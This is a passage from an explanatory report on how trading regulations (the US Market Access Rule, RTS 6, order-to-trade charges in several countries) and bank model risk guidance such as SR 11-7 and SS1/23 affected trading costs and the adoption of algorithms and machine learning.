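| Market maker's loss as the price moves in the next 15 seconds | 0.044 | −0.007 |
| What the market maker keeps after that loss | 0.023 | No significant change |
| Number of quotes | – | −24% |
| Number of trades | – | −15% |

Investors' costs therefore fell by about 6 per cent, and market makers' losses to better-informed traders by about 16 per cent. An investor saves only 40 cents on a $10,000 trade that would otherwise cost nearly $7 to make, but the savings come to $40,000 on every billion dollars of shares traded. Costs fell most in small stocks (by 0.005 per cent of the price) and least in large ones (by 0.002 per cent).

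Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the whole benefit went to investors through lower costs. Investors' costs fell by 0.004, and market makers' losses fell by a similar amount, 0.004 or 0.005, when measured over one or five seconds. Over 15 seconds, however, market makers' losses fell by 0.007, so they may have kept some of the gain.

The timing of individual orders supports the explanation, because the traders who trade against outdated prices became slower while the firms posting prices did not. The share of trades that hit a new best price between 0.1 and 0.2 milliseconds after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, and the share that took more than 0.9 milliseconds rose by 2.5 points. Market makers on Nasdaq became a little more likely to change their prices within three milliseconds of a trade on another exchange.

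The new checks could have lowered trading costs, but so could calmer markets. On 30 November 2011 the Federal Reserve and five other central banks announced joint measures to ease strains in money markets, and share prices jumped. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for an index of expected market volatility. They also compared their 80 medium and small US stocks with 80 Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the United States. Daily trades per stock fell by about 1,060 in the US group, from an average of under 6,000, and hardly changed in the Canadian group. Estimated trading costs fell in both countries, but almost three times as much in the United States. The Canadian comparison uses a cruder measure of cost and leaves out the large US stocks, because no Canadian companies were big enough to match them.

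Two other tests make coincidence less likely. The researchers found no significant change around 30 November 2012, so the result is not a seasonal pattern. They also found no fall in market makers' losses when the first part of the rule took effect in July 2011, which suggests that the credit and capital checks caused the result, rather than the written procedures or the new attention to risk.

The study's evidence on who left is weaker because its data do not name the traders. The researchers inferred from slower reactions and from fewer quotes and trades that some strategies had left. A firm might have quit, moved its business to a faster broker, or stayed and traded less. The researchers also did not count what brokers spent on the checks, which may have used up part of the saving. If Knight was typical, some brokers had not really installed the checks by the end of January 2012, and the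 full effect would be larger than the one measured.

### Testing the software as well as the orders

The European Union regulates trading software as well as the orders it sends. Its main law on securities markets, MiFID II, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have systems that can handle the volume, stay within limits and prevent incorrect orders, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*. Another regulation, Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), sets out these duties in more detail.

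Before using an algorithm, a firm must test that it works with the exchange's systems and behaves as intended in stressed markets. It must then release the algorithm in a controlled way, the step that went wrong at Knight. The firm also needs a "kill switch" that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Every year it must assess its own compliance and write a validation report.

Britain kept these duties after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money and found that they released algorithms slowly and in phases, beginning with small pilot trades that they watched closely. Many repeated the whole approval process before using an algorithm in a new market, even if it had run for years in another.

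The testing duties in RTS 6, or the caution that goes with them, delay the use of new algorithms. The FCA gives no figure for how long the process takes or how many algorithms firms abandon during it. After Knight Capital's trading failure, a sensible firm would run pilot trades even if no regulator required them, so without a comparison group we cannot say how much of the delay comes from RTS 6.

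The review found that all ten firms had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, and that their self-assessments were better than in a 2018 review. But some firms had left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments, including outsourced technology and training for compliance staff. At some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the people who built them. Firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' stress tests. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations from two of the ten firms to make sure they improved.

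National supervisors in the EU have applied the rules differently. In February 2026 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing on the areas where they had diverged, including pre-trade checks, testing and outsourcing. The briefing also covers AI, which firms now use widely in algorithmic trading. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the annual self-assessment.

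AI could make the duty to test more expensive. Firms have to decide which changes to an algorithm are "material", and after a material change the algorithm must go through testing and approval again. This is manageable when a programmer rewrites the code twice a year, but if a model retrains itself on new data every night, the firm needs another way to decide when it has changed enough to require new tests.

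### The American futures rule that never took effect

A separate US agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required checks on automated orders at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time and hand over their algorithms' source code on request, without a subpoena.

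The industry objected to nearly all of this. In 2016 the CFTC cut the three layers of checks to two and changed the source-code provisions, but firms still complained that the controls overlapped and that the costs outweighed the benefits. The agency abandoned the plan by three votes to two (CFTC, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal would have frozen in place a list of controls drawn up in 2015. The CFTC instead proposed three general principles requiring exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. Brian Quintenz, who voted with Tarbert, said these principles merely codified what exchanges were already doing.

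Electronic trading kept growing without the rule. It made up more than 91 per cent of the futures market in September 2013 (Gensler, 2013, *Chairman Gary Gensler's Statement of Support*) and about 96 per cent by 2019. Tarbert added that futures volumes had risen by more than half since the 2015 proposal.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the rule would have slowed automation. They count all electronic trading, which includes orders people enter by hand as well as orders sent by algorithms. Electronic trading already made up most of the market before the CFTC proposed the rule, so its share could not have risen much further. The market also grew during the more than four years the proposal was pending, so the prospect of the rule evidently did not drive many traders away.

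The futures market had checks too. Industry surveys found that exchanges and firms had widely adopted controls after a sudden crash in 2010 alarmed the industry. A study that used futures as an unregulated comparison for shares would therefore underestimate the effect of such checks.

Voluntary controls did not always work in time. In September and October 2019, one type of interest-rate future reportedly generated ten times its usual volume of data as algorithms flooded the exchange with messages. The exchange raised its penalties and began disconnecting repeat offenders. Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawing the proposal, thought compulsory limits could well have prevented the episode. That may be right, but the exchange fixed the problem itself, and the proposal's limits might have been too high to make a difference.

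### Was the faster technology a better one?

After the Market Access Rule took effect, the market had about a quarter fewer quotes and 15 per cent fewer trades, and some of the fastest strategies seem to have disappeared, but investors were paying less to trade. The rule looks like a setback by the usual measures of adoption, which track activity and leave out what investors pay.

This is because being first by a tenth of a millisecond is worth a lot to the trader and almost nothing to anyone else. In the example of the $100 share, the price would have reached $100.20 a moment later no matter who traded first. The fast trader's 15 cents came from the market maker, who recovered it from ordinary investors. Traders will still pay heavily for faster connections, because each loses money by being second. As with the third-party harm described at the start, the buyer of the technology has no reason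 to count the losses to others.

This argument concerns the race for speed, not automation in general. Tarbert credits the move from floor trading to electronic markets with narrower spreads and lower costs, and the Market Access Rule left nearly all of those gains in place. Investors benefit when market makers are fast, because a firm that can quickly withdraw an old price can offer a better one. If the brokers' checks had delayed cancellations as much as new orders, that benefit might well have disappeared.

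The SEC wrote the rule to stop faulty orders and unpaid losses. That gain was unintended, and arose because the checks mainly affected the traders who were costing everyone else money. Regulators who have deliberately tried to restrain fast traders, with charges on excess orders or with Germany's high-frequency trading law, have had to decide which orders to discourage, and they could easily discourage market makers' orders by mistake.

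## Why did charges on excess orders hurt some stock markets and not others?

Stock markets in Italy, Canada and Norway all began charging for excess orders in 2012. Trading conditions worsened in Italy and Canada, but researchers found no clear change in Norway, even though it allowed fewer orders per trade than Italy before charging. Norway exempted many of the orders that market makers need to send, which probably matters more than how many orders it allowed per trade, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

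Most such charges depend on the order-to-trade ratio, which is the number of orders a trader sends, changes or cancels, divided by the number of completed trades. Suppose a trader sends 100,000 orders in a month and completes 1,000 trades, a ratio of 100. If the exchange allows 70 orders per trade, the trader gets 70,000 orders free and pays for the other 30,000. At the Oslo exchange's rate of 0.05 kroner an order, the bill is 1,500 kroner, or roughly €200 at the time. The trader could avoid the charge by sending fewer orders or by completing 429 more trades.

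### Why traders cancel so many orders

Some traders cancel orders because they never meant to trade. A manipulator can post large sell orders to scare others into lowering their prices, buy cheaply and then cancel. According to the Government Office for Science's 2012 pilot study, *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*, regulators worried about such manipulation and about a wasteful race for faster technology. Exchanges and trading firms mostly wanted to stop badly written programs from overloading their systems. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compare the problem to road congestion, because a trader who floods an exchange with orders imposes costs on its other users.

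Market makers have good reason to cancel orders, because they lose money when a faster trader accepts an outdated price. They therefore change their prices whenever news arrives. A firm that offers to buy and sell 200 different shares may have to replace 400 orders after an interest-rate announcement without making a single trade. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, cite Nordic evidence that market making accounts for more than 80 per cent of the orders high-frequency traders send. A charge on orders that don't lead to trades therefore falls largely on market makers, the firms that offer prices to everyone else.

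### Italy

The Milan exchange introduced its charge on 2 April 2012, reportedly at the request of CONSOB, the Italian market regulator. The exchange counted every order a firm entered and allowed 100 per trade before the charge applied. It calculated the ratio of orders to trades daily, so a firm could not offset a high ratio on one day with a low ratio on another.

Friederich and Payne matched 51 Italian stocks with 51 of similar size and turnover from five other European countries, and compared the two months before the charge with the two months after. The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, did not change significantly. But depth, the quantity on offer, fell by about 20 per cent at the best prices and 30 per cent across the best five. These percentages seem to be based on the foreign stocks' average; measured against the Italian stocks' own estimated average, the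 falls are nearer 16 and 22 per cent. The price impact, how far the price moved over the next ten trades, rose by around 45 per cent, from about 0.010 to 0.015 per cent of the price. Someone buying a few shares would hardly have noticed, but a pension fund selling a large holding would have driven the price down further.

Depth fell most away from the best prices, which makes sense because orders there seldom trade. They raise a firm's ratio of orders to trades, so a firm trying to lower that ratio will drop them first.

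The size of the response is harder to explain, because the charge could not exceed €1,000 per firm per day. CONSOB found that before the charge began, only seven of the exchange's roughly 90 member firms had average ratios above the limit. The market's average ratio, which had been between 30 and 200, then fell to 10 or less, and almost no firm paid anything. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms affected feared CONSOB would do something harsher if they carried on.

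### Canada

Canada's charge began a day earlier than Italy's and had no free allowance. IIROC, the body that monitors Canadian trading, had recovered its costs through a fee on trades. From 1 April 2012 it also charged for every message, including new orders, changes and cancellations.

Malinova, Park and Riordan compared 248 stocks in March and April in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (2013), allowing for expected volatility in the US market. Messages fell by about 30 per cent and spreads rose by 9 per cent. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found a smaller drop of about 20 per cent in high-frequency traders' messages. Malinova and colleagues had no unaffected stocks for comparison, so another event in Canada that April could have contributed, but they point out that US message traffic did not fall similarly.

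It is less clear who paid for the wider spreads. In the 2013 version, large institutions paid more to trade immediately. Small investors did not pay significantly more, but they did worse on orders they left waiting. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012), another version of the paper, reports that spreads rose by 13 per cent and that small investors paid spreads 9 per cent larger. In both versions, the charge made trading more expensive overall.

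As in Italy, the sums were small. The new charge was about 0.022 cents a message, and the average message-heavy trader sent 250,000 messages and made around 5,000 trades a day, so it paid about $55 a day for messages. The fee per trade also rose, from an estimated 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents, which added about $165 a day. Most of the extra cost therefore came from the fee on trades, so the study isolates the effect of a message charge less cleanly than its results suggest.

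Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty strengthened the charge's effect. IIROC divided its costs among traders according to their share of all messages, and it published no past totals. A market maker therefore had to guess its bill, knowing that its share would grow if other heavy users cut back.

### Norway

The Oslo exchange announced its charge in May 2012 and introduced it on 1 September. The limit was 70 orders per trade over a month. Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks that had high ratios early in the year with stocks that had low ones, before and after the charge began. They found no significant change in spreads, depth or volatility. (They also write that spreads in Italy had risen by 15 per cent, but the published Italian study found no significant change.)

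The finding of "no significant change" in Norway is consistent with no harm, but also with as much harm to depth as in Italy. In the version of the test with the most controls, depth in the high-ratio stocks fell by 48,000 kroner relative to the others, about a sixth of what was typically on offer in such stocks. That is close to the fall at the best prices in Italy. The margin of error runs from a fall of about half to a rise of nearly a fifth.

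Jørgensen and colleagues also compared Oslo with rival exchanges that traded the same stocks. Relative to those exchanges, Oslo's spreads narrowed slightly and its depth did not change significantly. This is more reassuring, but in Italy the charge reduced total depth across all exchanges. If that happened in Norway too, a comparison with rivals could miss some of the damage.

The evidence that traders changed their behaviour is also mixed. In 64 cases, a trader's ratio in a particular stock was above 50 in May, and by September these ratios had fallen by an average of 36 per cent. But unusually high ratios tend to fall back the next month even without a charge, and the ratios that started below 50 rose by an average of 54 per cent.

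### Germany

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act did much more than impose a charge. It amended the laws on exchanges, banking and securities trading, according to BaFin (2014), the German financial regulator. Deutsche Börse, Germany's main exchange operator, reports in *Balancing regulatory requirements* that order-to-trade limits and fees for excessive use of its systems took effect in December 2013, and that high-frequency traders needed licences from November 2013 or February 2014. From 1 April 2014, traders also had to flag orders that came from algorithms, according to Deutsche Börse's *High-frequency trading*.

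The Act left exchanges to decide how to calculate the ratio. *Regulating Automated Trading*, by the futures industry's trade body FIA, describes how the derivatives exchange Eurex did this. Some Eurex products hardly trade, so even a good market maker in them has a very high ratio. A trader who sends three orders and makes no trades has an infinite ratio. Eurex took account of market makers when it designed its limits, and set a minimum level of activity below which the limits did not apply. It also met with the firms most likely to break them.

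Haferkorn and Zimmermann (2015), in *The German High-Frequency Trading Act*, examined how the Act affected market quality. Haferkorn (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading and its Role in Fragmented Markets*, compared countries and found that the prices of large German companies' shares differed more between Deutsche Börse and its rival Chi-X after the Act. Fast traders normally close such gaps by buying on the cheaper exchange and selling on the more expensive one, so the result suggests that they became less active or slower. But licences, limits, usage fees and flags were all introduced within about five months, so the order-to-trade limits may not have caused the wider gaps.

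| Market and start | What the charge or limit covered | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, April 2012 | Orders above 100 per trade each day, at €0.01 to €0.025 each | 51 Italian and 51 foreign stocks | Depth down 20–30%, price impact up 45%, spreads unchanged |
| Canada, April 2012 | Every message, at about $0.00022 | 248 stocks, before and after | Messages down 30%, spreads up 9% |
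| Norway, September 2012 | Orders above 70 per trade each month, at 0.05 kroner each, with exemptions | Stocks with high and low ratios | No significant change, but imprecise |
| Germany, December 2013 | Limits set by each exchange, alongside licences and flags | Germany and other countries | Wider price gaps between exchanges |

### Did Oslo's exemptions protect market makers?

Jørgensen and colleagues think the Norwegian charge did no harm because the Oslo exchange designed it to encourage firms to offer prices. The exchange mainly counted orders that a trader cancelled or made less attractive within one second. It did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved the price or quantity.

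Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at 99.95 and sell it at 100.05, then raises both prices by 0.20 after good news. The higher buying price is an improvement, so it doesn't count. The higher selling price is worse for other traders, but it counts only if the old offer was less than a second old. At most about half of the market maker's changes therefore count. If the trader in the earlier example were this market maker, the exchange would count no more than 50,000 of the 100,000 orders. The ratio would be at most 50, and the trader would avoid the charge because of these exemptions, which Milan did not have.

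Oslo also exempted orders that must trade immediately or lapse, which suit a trader racing to accept an outdated price. Jørgensen and colleagues expected the charge to affect such traders, but some could probably have avoided it by using these orders.

The experience of an American exchange gives some support to the idea that exemptions matter. In June 2012 Direct Edge began penalising firms that sent more than 100 messages per trade over a month. Oslo also used a monthly ratio, but Direct Edge counted messages of every kind. It dropped the scheme after three months, telling the SEC that the penalty might have discouraged firms from offering shares at several prices, especially in less active stocks. This is the exchange's own account, but it closely matches what happened to depth in Milan.

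India's experience fits less well. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, studied two charges on futures on individual shares at the National Stock Exchange. The first applied to all orders and improved liquidity. The second exempted market makers and any order within 1 per cent of the latest price, and it had little effect, apparently because traders moved their orders inside the 1 per cent band.

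A charge without exemptions does not always do harm. The effect seems to depend on who sends the excess orders, and exemptions help when those people are market makers. In India, the traders who cut back most were neither institutions nor firms trading with their own money, and market makers then lost less to people who traded at their outdated prices. In Canada, the market makers cut back. A difference in who sends the orders is also the simplest way to reconcile these results with the American checks on orders, which slowed traders who exploited market makers more than they slowed market makers.

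### Other reasons the results might differ

Oslo's charge may have been too easy to avoid. The exchange told Jørgensen and colleagues that nobody had ever paid it. They reply that some traders had been far above the limit, with one ratio reaching 944 in May 2012. But they included orders that the exchange exempts, so we don't know how many traders would have owed anything under the exchange's calculation.

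Oslo also had a lower ratio to begin with. It averaged about 17 in the spring of 2012, while Milan's daily averages ranged from 30 to 200 before its charge. The figures were calculated differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that fewer traders in Oslo depended on sending huge numbers of orders.

Traders' ability to move to other exchanges explains little of the difference. They could not avoid the Canadian charge by switching exchanges within Canada, because IIROC monitored all of them. Italian stocks also traded on exchanges without a charge, yet Milan's share of trading fell only from 82 to 79 per cent. Friederich and Payne suggest that the same few market makers may operate on every exchange, or that the smaller exchanges take their prices from Milan. In Norway, the Oslo exchange's role in setting prices hardly changed.

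Taxes cannot explain the initial fall in depth in Italy. Italy did not tax high-speed trading until 2013, and France, which supplied some of the comparison stocks, introduced its transaction tax in August 2012, after the study period. Taxes matter more for longer studies, such as Capelle-Blancard's *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* (2017), which examined Italian trading from 2011 to 2013. Aggarwal and colleagues report that it found no significant effect of the charge on liquidity or volatility. The harm may have faded as firms adapted, although Friederich and Payne got similar results when they extended the period after the charge from two months to four.

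A different complication in Norway was that the Oslo exchange started closing an hour earlier in the same month that the charge began, which shortened its daily overlap with New York. This probably mattered most for Norway's largest companies, which tended to have high ratios and some of which also trade in New York.

### Fewer messages do not mean less technology

These studies measure message traffic and market quality, but neither shows how much firms invested in algorithms. A firm that wants to avoid a charge can write the charge's rules into its software, as Jørgensen and colleagues expect successful traders to do. That takes programmers and testing, so spending on algorithms could rise while the number of messages falls. Another firm might close its trading desk, which would also reduce the number of messages.

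The Canadian data identify individual traders, but the study covers only three months, which is too short to reveal much about investment. Friederich and Payne could not see which firm had sent which order. Traders on German exchanges must flag their algorithms, but this became compulsory four months after the order-to-trade limits, so there is no flagged record of how firms used algorithms before the limits.

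## Does model risk management delay machine learning in banks?

It is hard to tell whether model risk management delays machine learning in banks, because outsiders rarely hear about the plans that banks abandon. Model risk management is the set of procedures by which a bank lists, tests, approves and monitors the quantitative models it relies on. American regulators set out the standard version in guidance issued in 2011, when few banks used machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote). Banks complain that the checks take a lot of staff time, and some say that cautious risk departments may be holding AI back. Several also say that the guidance helps them adopt AI. Nearly all the evidence for either claim comes from people with an interest in the answer.

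### A credit model's route to approval

The procedure for managing model risk comes from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The guidance covers almost any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a numerical estimate. A model can cause losses because it is wrong, or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

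Suppose a large bank working under this guidance wants to replace its personal loan scorecard, which adds up points for things like income and missed payments. It has built a new model that combines the results of 500 small decision trees. On past loans, the model was better than the scorecard at distinguishing borrowers who repaid from those who didn't.

The bank enters the model in its inventory while the developers are still building it. The entry lists the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned tests. If the bank later adapts the model for car loans and that version needs its own tests, the bank adds a separate entry for it.

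The bank then rates the model's risk. SR 11-7 sets no fixed scale, but banks commonly use three to five tiers. The guidance calls for more rigorous checks where a failure would do the bank more harm. A model that decides who gets a loan would probably go in the top tier, which gets the fullest review.

Next, the developers write documentation detailed enough for someone new to the model to understand how it works and where it fails. The project can stall here, because people who know a model well often see little point in writing it up. The developers should also be able to show that published research and industry practice generally support the design. Early users of machine learning in lending had less of both to cite, so this advice favoured familiar techniques. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a much stronger preference for proven designs in nuclear power.

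The model then undergoes independent validation by people who neither built it nor gain from its approval. They check whether its design and choice of variables make sense, and compare its predictions with the outcomes of loans from a period the developers did not use. If the model predicted that 4 per cent of a group would default and 7 per cent did, it needs more work. The validators also change the inputs slightly. If an extra $100 of income cuts an applicant's predicted risk from 9 per cent to 3 per cent, the model is unstable.

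Machine learning makes some of these tests less reliable. A model with thousands of adjustable parts can "overfit", or learn chance patterns in the old data that don't hold in new data. Developers usually check for this by testing the model on data held back from training. But the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) points out that the held-back data come from the same sample, which may not represent future customers. A model built and tested on loans from prosperous years could pass this test and still fail in a recession.

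Regulators want validation to provide "effective challenge", which takes much the same expertise, independence and standing expected under the 2026 guidance. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model is not independent, and one whom the head of lending can overrule has no standing. A record of getting models changed is a good sign that validators have standing.

After validation, the bank can approve the model. If the validators found serious faults, it should keep the model out of use until the developers fix them, or allow it only under tight limits, for example on loans below $5,000. If the developers cannot fix the faults within the model's design, the bank should reject the model. If there isn't enough data to test the model properly, the bank may still use it, provided it tells senior management and adds other controls. Risk staff can also grant temporary exceptions with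 a deadline for finishing the tests.

SR 11-7 allowed these exceptions, so it never required a bank to finish every test before using a new technique. A bank that always waits until testing is complete is stricter than its regulators asked, though an individual risk manager may reasonably prefer not to sign an exception.

Once the model is running, the bank reviews it at least once a year and tracks how often loan officers overrule it, since frequent overruling suggests that the model needs work. After any material change, the bank has to validate the model again, which creates the same problem as with trading algorithms that retrain every night. Finally, internal audit checks that everyone else followed the procedure.

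### Where the time goes

Much of a new model's wait for validation may be caused by the time staff spend on other models. In 2026 the trade publication Risk.net surveyed 44 banks, and its article *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* reports complaints that scarce staff are busy validating models of limited importance. According to the survey's summary page, *Model Risk*, some banks' model risk teams manage as few as 25 to 74 models, while one very large US bank has between 2,500 and 4,999. The teams' AI workload is growing but their resources are flat.

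Old models can hold up new ones. Suppose a bank's validation team can complete 60 full validations a year. The bank validates its 60 high-risk models every two years and its 120 lower-risk models every four years, so each group takes up 30 validations a year. A new credit model then has to wait, even if nobody doubts it. If the bank validates the lower-risk models every six years instead, they take up only 20 validations a year, which leaves room for ten new models. Validating lower-risk models less often could therefore speed up the adoption of machine learning more than any special provision for AI.

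ProSight (2026), an industry association, surveyed model risk staff before the American guidance changed that April. Banks of all sizes reported having too few people. Asked what kept them from expanding their validation work, 69 per cent cited cost and 55 per cent cited talent. Model risk staff have a reason to say that their departments need more money, and ProSight, which runs a consortium for model validation, also benefits if banks think validation is important. But a shortage of validators who understand machine learning is plausible, since the same people could usually get jobs building the models.

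Forty per cent of ProSight's respondents said that their bank would suspend a model after a severe enough finding until someone fixed the problem. Banks are much more lenient with models they buy. About nine in ten outsource some of their model work, and only 2 per cent of respondents thought vendors did very well or extremely well at explaining the hidden workings of their products. Yet 96 per cent had not dropped a vendor over such deficiencies in three years. For these models, the requirement evidently led to more paperwork and monitoring but seldom stopped banks from using the technology.

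This fits an older complaint about model risk management in general. A dealer in Risk.net's *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks* argued that regulators had caused "a tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance". Bankers tend to say this about most regulation, but if it is right here, some compliance spending did not make banks safer, and a bank could cut it without taking more risk.

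### Telling rejected applicants why

American lenders also have a duty, set by law rather than guidance, to explain why they deny credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law for many lenders, said that using a complex algorithm did not excuse a lender from giving reasons.

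A scorecard makes it easy to find the main reason an applicant was rejected. If the applicant got 20 points for credit history when the average was 45, and 30 points for income when the average was 35, the main reason was credit history. The decision-tree model has no such list of points, because the effect of one fact about the applicant may depend on another.

The best-known solution borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, and goes by the name SHAP. Suppose the model gives an average applicant a 10 per cent chance of default and gives this applicant 25 per cent. She has heavy debts and a short credit history. The software calculates what the model would predict if only some of these facts applied:

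| Debts | Credit history | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 10% |
| Heavy | Average | 14% |
| Average | Short | 16% |
| Heavy | Short | 25% |

If the software adds her debts first, they raise the risk by 4 points (from 10 to 14). If it adds them second, they raise it by 9 (from 16 to 25), for an average of 6.5. Her short credit history adds 6 points if it comes first and 11 if it comes second, for an average of 8.5. The two averages add up to the full 15 points, and the bank would give her credit history as the first reason because its average is larger. With 50 facts there are far too many orders to try, so the software normally takes shortcuts.

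The method is less reliable when facts about applicants are correlated. To calculate the 14 per cent in the table, the software used a hypothetical applicant with heavy debts and an average credit history. If hardly any such people exist, the model has little basis for its prediction, and the reason the bank gives may be wrong. The Bank of England says that SHAP and two similar methods are now common in banks but are likely to mislead about which inputs matter. When its researchers tested them on data where the true ranking of the inputs was known, several combinations of method and model placed the 35th most important input among the top three.

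That test is stricter than necessary for credit refusals. A model may have learned to rely on the 35th input because it is correlated with a more important one. An explanation that names the 35th input then describes the model correctly, even though it misidentifies the more important factor, and a rejected applicant needs to know what the model used. Even so, a bank cannot easily tell whether the model relied on the wrong input or the explanation misdescribed the model, and a wrong explanation could lead an applicant to spend two years building a credit history when debt was the real obstacle.

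Risk.net's *From gatekeeper to coach* describes a large bank that had already moved its lending decisions to opaque machine learning when a model risk manager pointed out that the bank had to tell declined applicants why they were declined. Online lenders outside the banking system have the same duty, and some of them built their businesses on machine learning. This suggests that the duty to give reasons does not by itself keep complex models out, though we cannot count the banks that considered the duty and stayed with scorecards.

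The law probably encouraged lenders to look for better explanations. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released home-loan data for a public competition in explainable machine learning. A team from Duke University entered a model simple enough for a person to follow, and it predicted about as well as the opaque ones. However, academics developed SHAP and its main rival for machine learning in general, not for American lenders, so the law explains some of the demand for these methods but not their invention.

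The Duke result also affects how much a delay would matter. The Bank of England told banks that traditional techniques may be the better choice where machine learning predicts only slightly better. If the duty to give reasons leads a bank to choose a simpler model that is nearly as accurate, measured adoption slows, but the bank and its customers lose very little.

### What British banks told their regulator

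Britain's equivalent of SR 11-7 is Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), which took effect in May 2024. It comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Like the American guidance, it covers model inventories, risk ratings, independent validation and monitoring, but the Authority wrote it with machine learning in mind.

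In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was holding back AI, one for smaller and UK-focused banks, one for the largest international banks and one for insurers. Several participants said SS1/23 was pragmatic and enabled responsible adoption. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

But participants in the same meetings also said that a bank's second line, the risk and compliance staff who check the business units, remained cautious about AI, and that this "may delay AI deployment pipelines". They disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. They thought it might come from having too few people who understood the technology, and from wanting to be able to prove that the bank had met its supervisors' expectations.

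Only some of these causes come from regulation. A bank that lacks experts would be slow even without SS1/23, and any sensible owner would want a lending model checked before it went live. But the wish to prove compliance is an effect of regulation, even if the regulator never asked for so much proof. Bankers can therefore praise the text of SS1/23 and still lose months to the way their colleagues apply it.

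Participants also named causes of delay that have little to do with model risk management. Contracts with AI suppliers took a long time because many suppliers did not know what a regulated bank needs. Data protection assessments slowed some projects, and international firms had to satisfy different regulators at once. When a bank's AI project is late, validation may be only part of the reason.

The praise deserves some caution, because firms were talking to their supervisor with FCA and Treasury officials present. The notes do not name the speakers, but the officials knew who they were. A bank that has spent heavily on compliance may also prefer the present guidance to a new law. The Bank of England has a duty to support growth as well as safety, so it would like to hear that its guidance does both. The admission about the second line is a little more persuasive, since it reflects badly on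 the firms.

In October 2025 the consultancy Oliver Wyman gathered heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies. They reported that complying with SS1/23 had significantly increased headcount and required them to redesign their processes, but they welcomed its clarity and the higher standing it gave model risk within their firms. Their approval is not surprising, since they run the departments that grew. Oliver Wyman sells advice on the subject. Nobody at the meeting seems to have represented the lending teams waiting for approval of their models, and the summary gives no figures for cost or delay.

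One problem discussed at that meeting was what counts as a model. Banks have an incentive to classify a tool as something else, because that removes much of the work. Members of an official advisory group complained of the reverse problem in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They said banks often rate generative AI as high-risk under frameworks such as SS1/23, which makes it difficult to apply lighter controls to harmless uses. A tool that summarises meetings could then face much the same review as one that approves mortgages.

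The regulator's inspections had found banks rating their models too low. Some banks listed machine-learning models as low complexity in their inventories, although under their own policies every such model was at least medium. The regulator also thought that banks checked these models too rarely after launch, since six months could be too long between checks for a model that keeps adjusting itself. It suggested keeping an approved fallback model ready. This may be the most practical way safety work could support adoption, because a bank that can return to its old scorecard within an hour risks less by trying the new model.

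The consultancy CRA (2026) predicts that banks with durable governance, based on each model's importance, will deploy AI "faster and more confidently" than banks that treat model risk mainly as a compliance exercise. This is plausible because a board may approve a project sooner if it trusts the people who checked it. But CRA doesn't compare the two kinds of bank, and well-run banks may simply be better at both governance and technology.

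### The comparison nobody has made

None of the regulators, banks and consultants in this dispute cites a study that isolates the effect of SR 11-7 or SS1/23 on the use of machine learning. They rely on surveys and meetings, which can show that validation takes staff and that some projects wait for it, but not how many more models banks would have used without the guidance or how many of those would have failed.

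American regulators adopted their guidance on model risk management at different times, which offers one way to test whether it delays machine learning. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in 2011, but the FDIC did not adopt it for the banks it supervises until June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes the 2011 guidance as mainly relevant to institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. A researcher could therefore examine whether machine learning use slowed after 2017 at FDIC-supervised banks somewhat above that size, compared with OCC-supervised banks of the same size that had followed the guidance for six years.

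The comparison would have three problems. Some FDIC-supervised banks had probably adopted the procedures early because their auditors or consultants recommended them. Few banks of that size were using machine learning in 2017, so there was little for the guidance to slow. The worst problem is that banks do not publish their model inventories. Researchers would have to rely on indirect signs such as job advertisements for data scientists, which show an interest in machine learning but not whether a model passed validation. Regulators can request the inventories, with the dates each model entered testing and went live, so they could probably answer the question themselves.

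### The American rewrite of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three American agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a much shorter text, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
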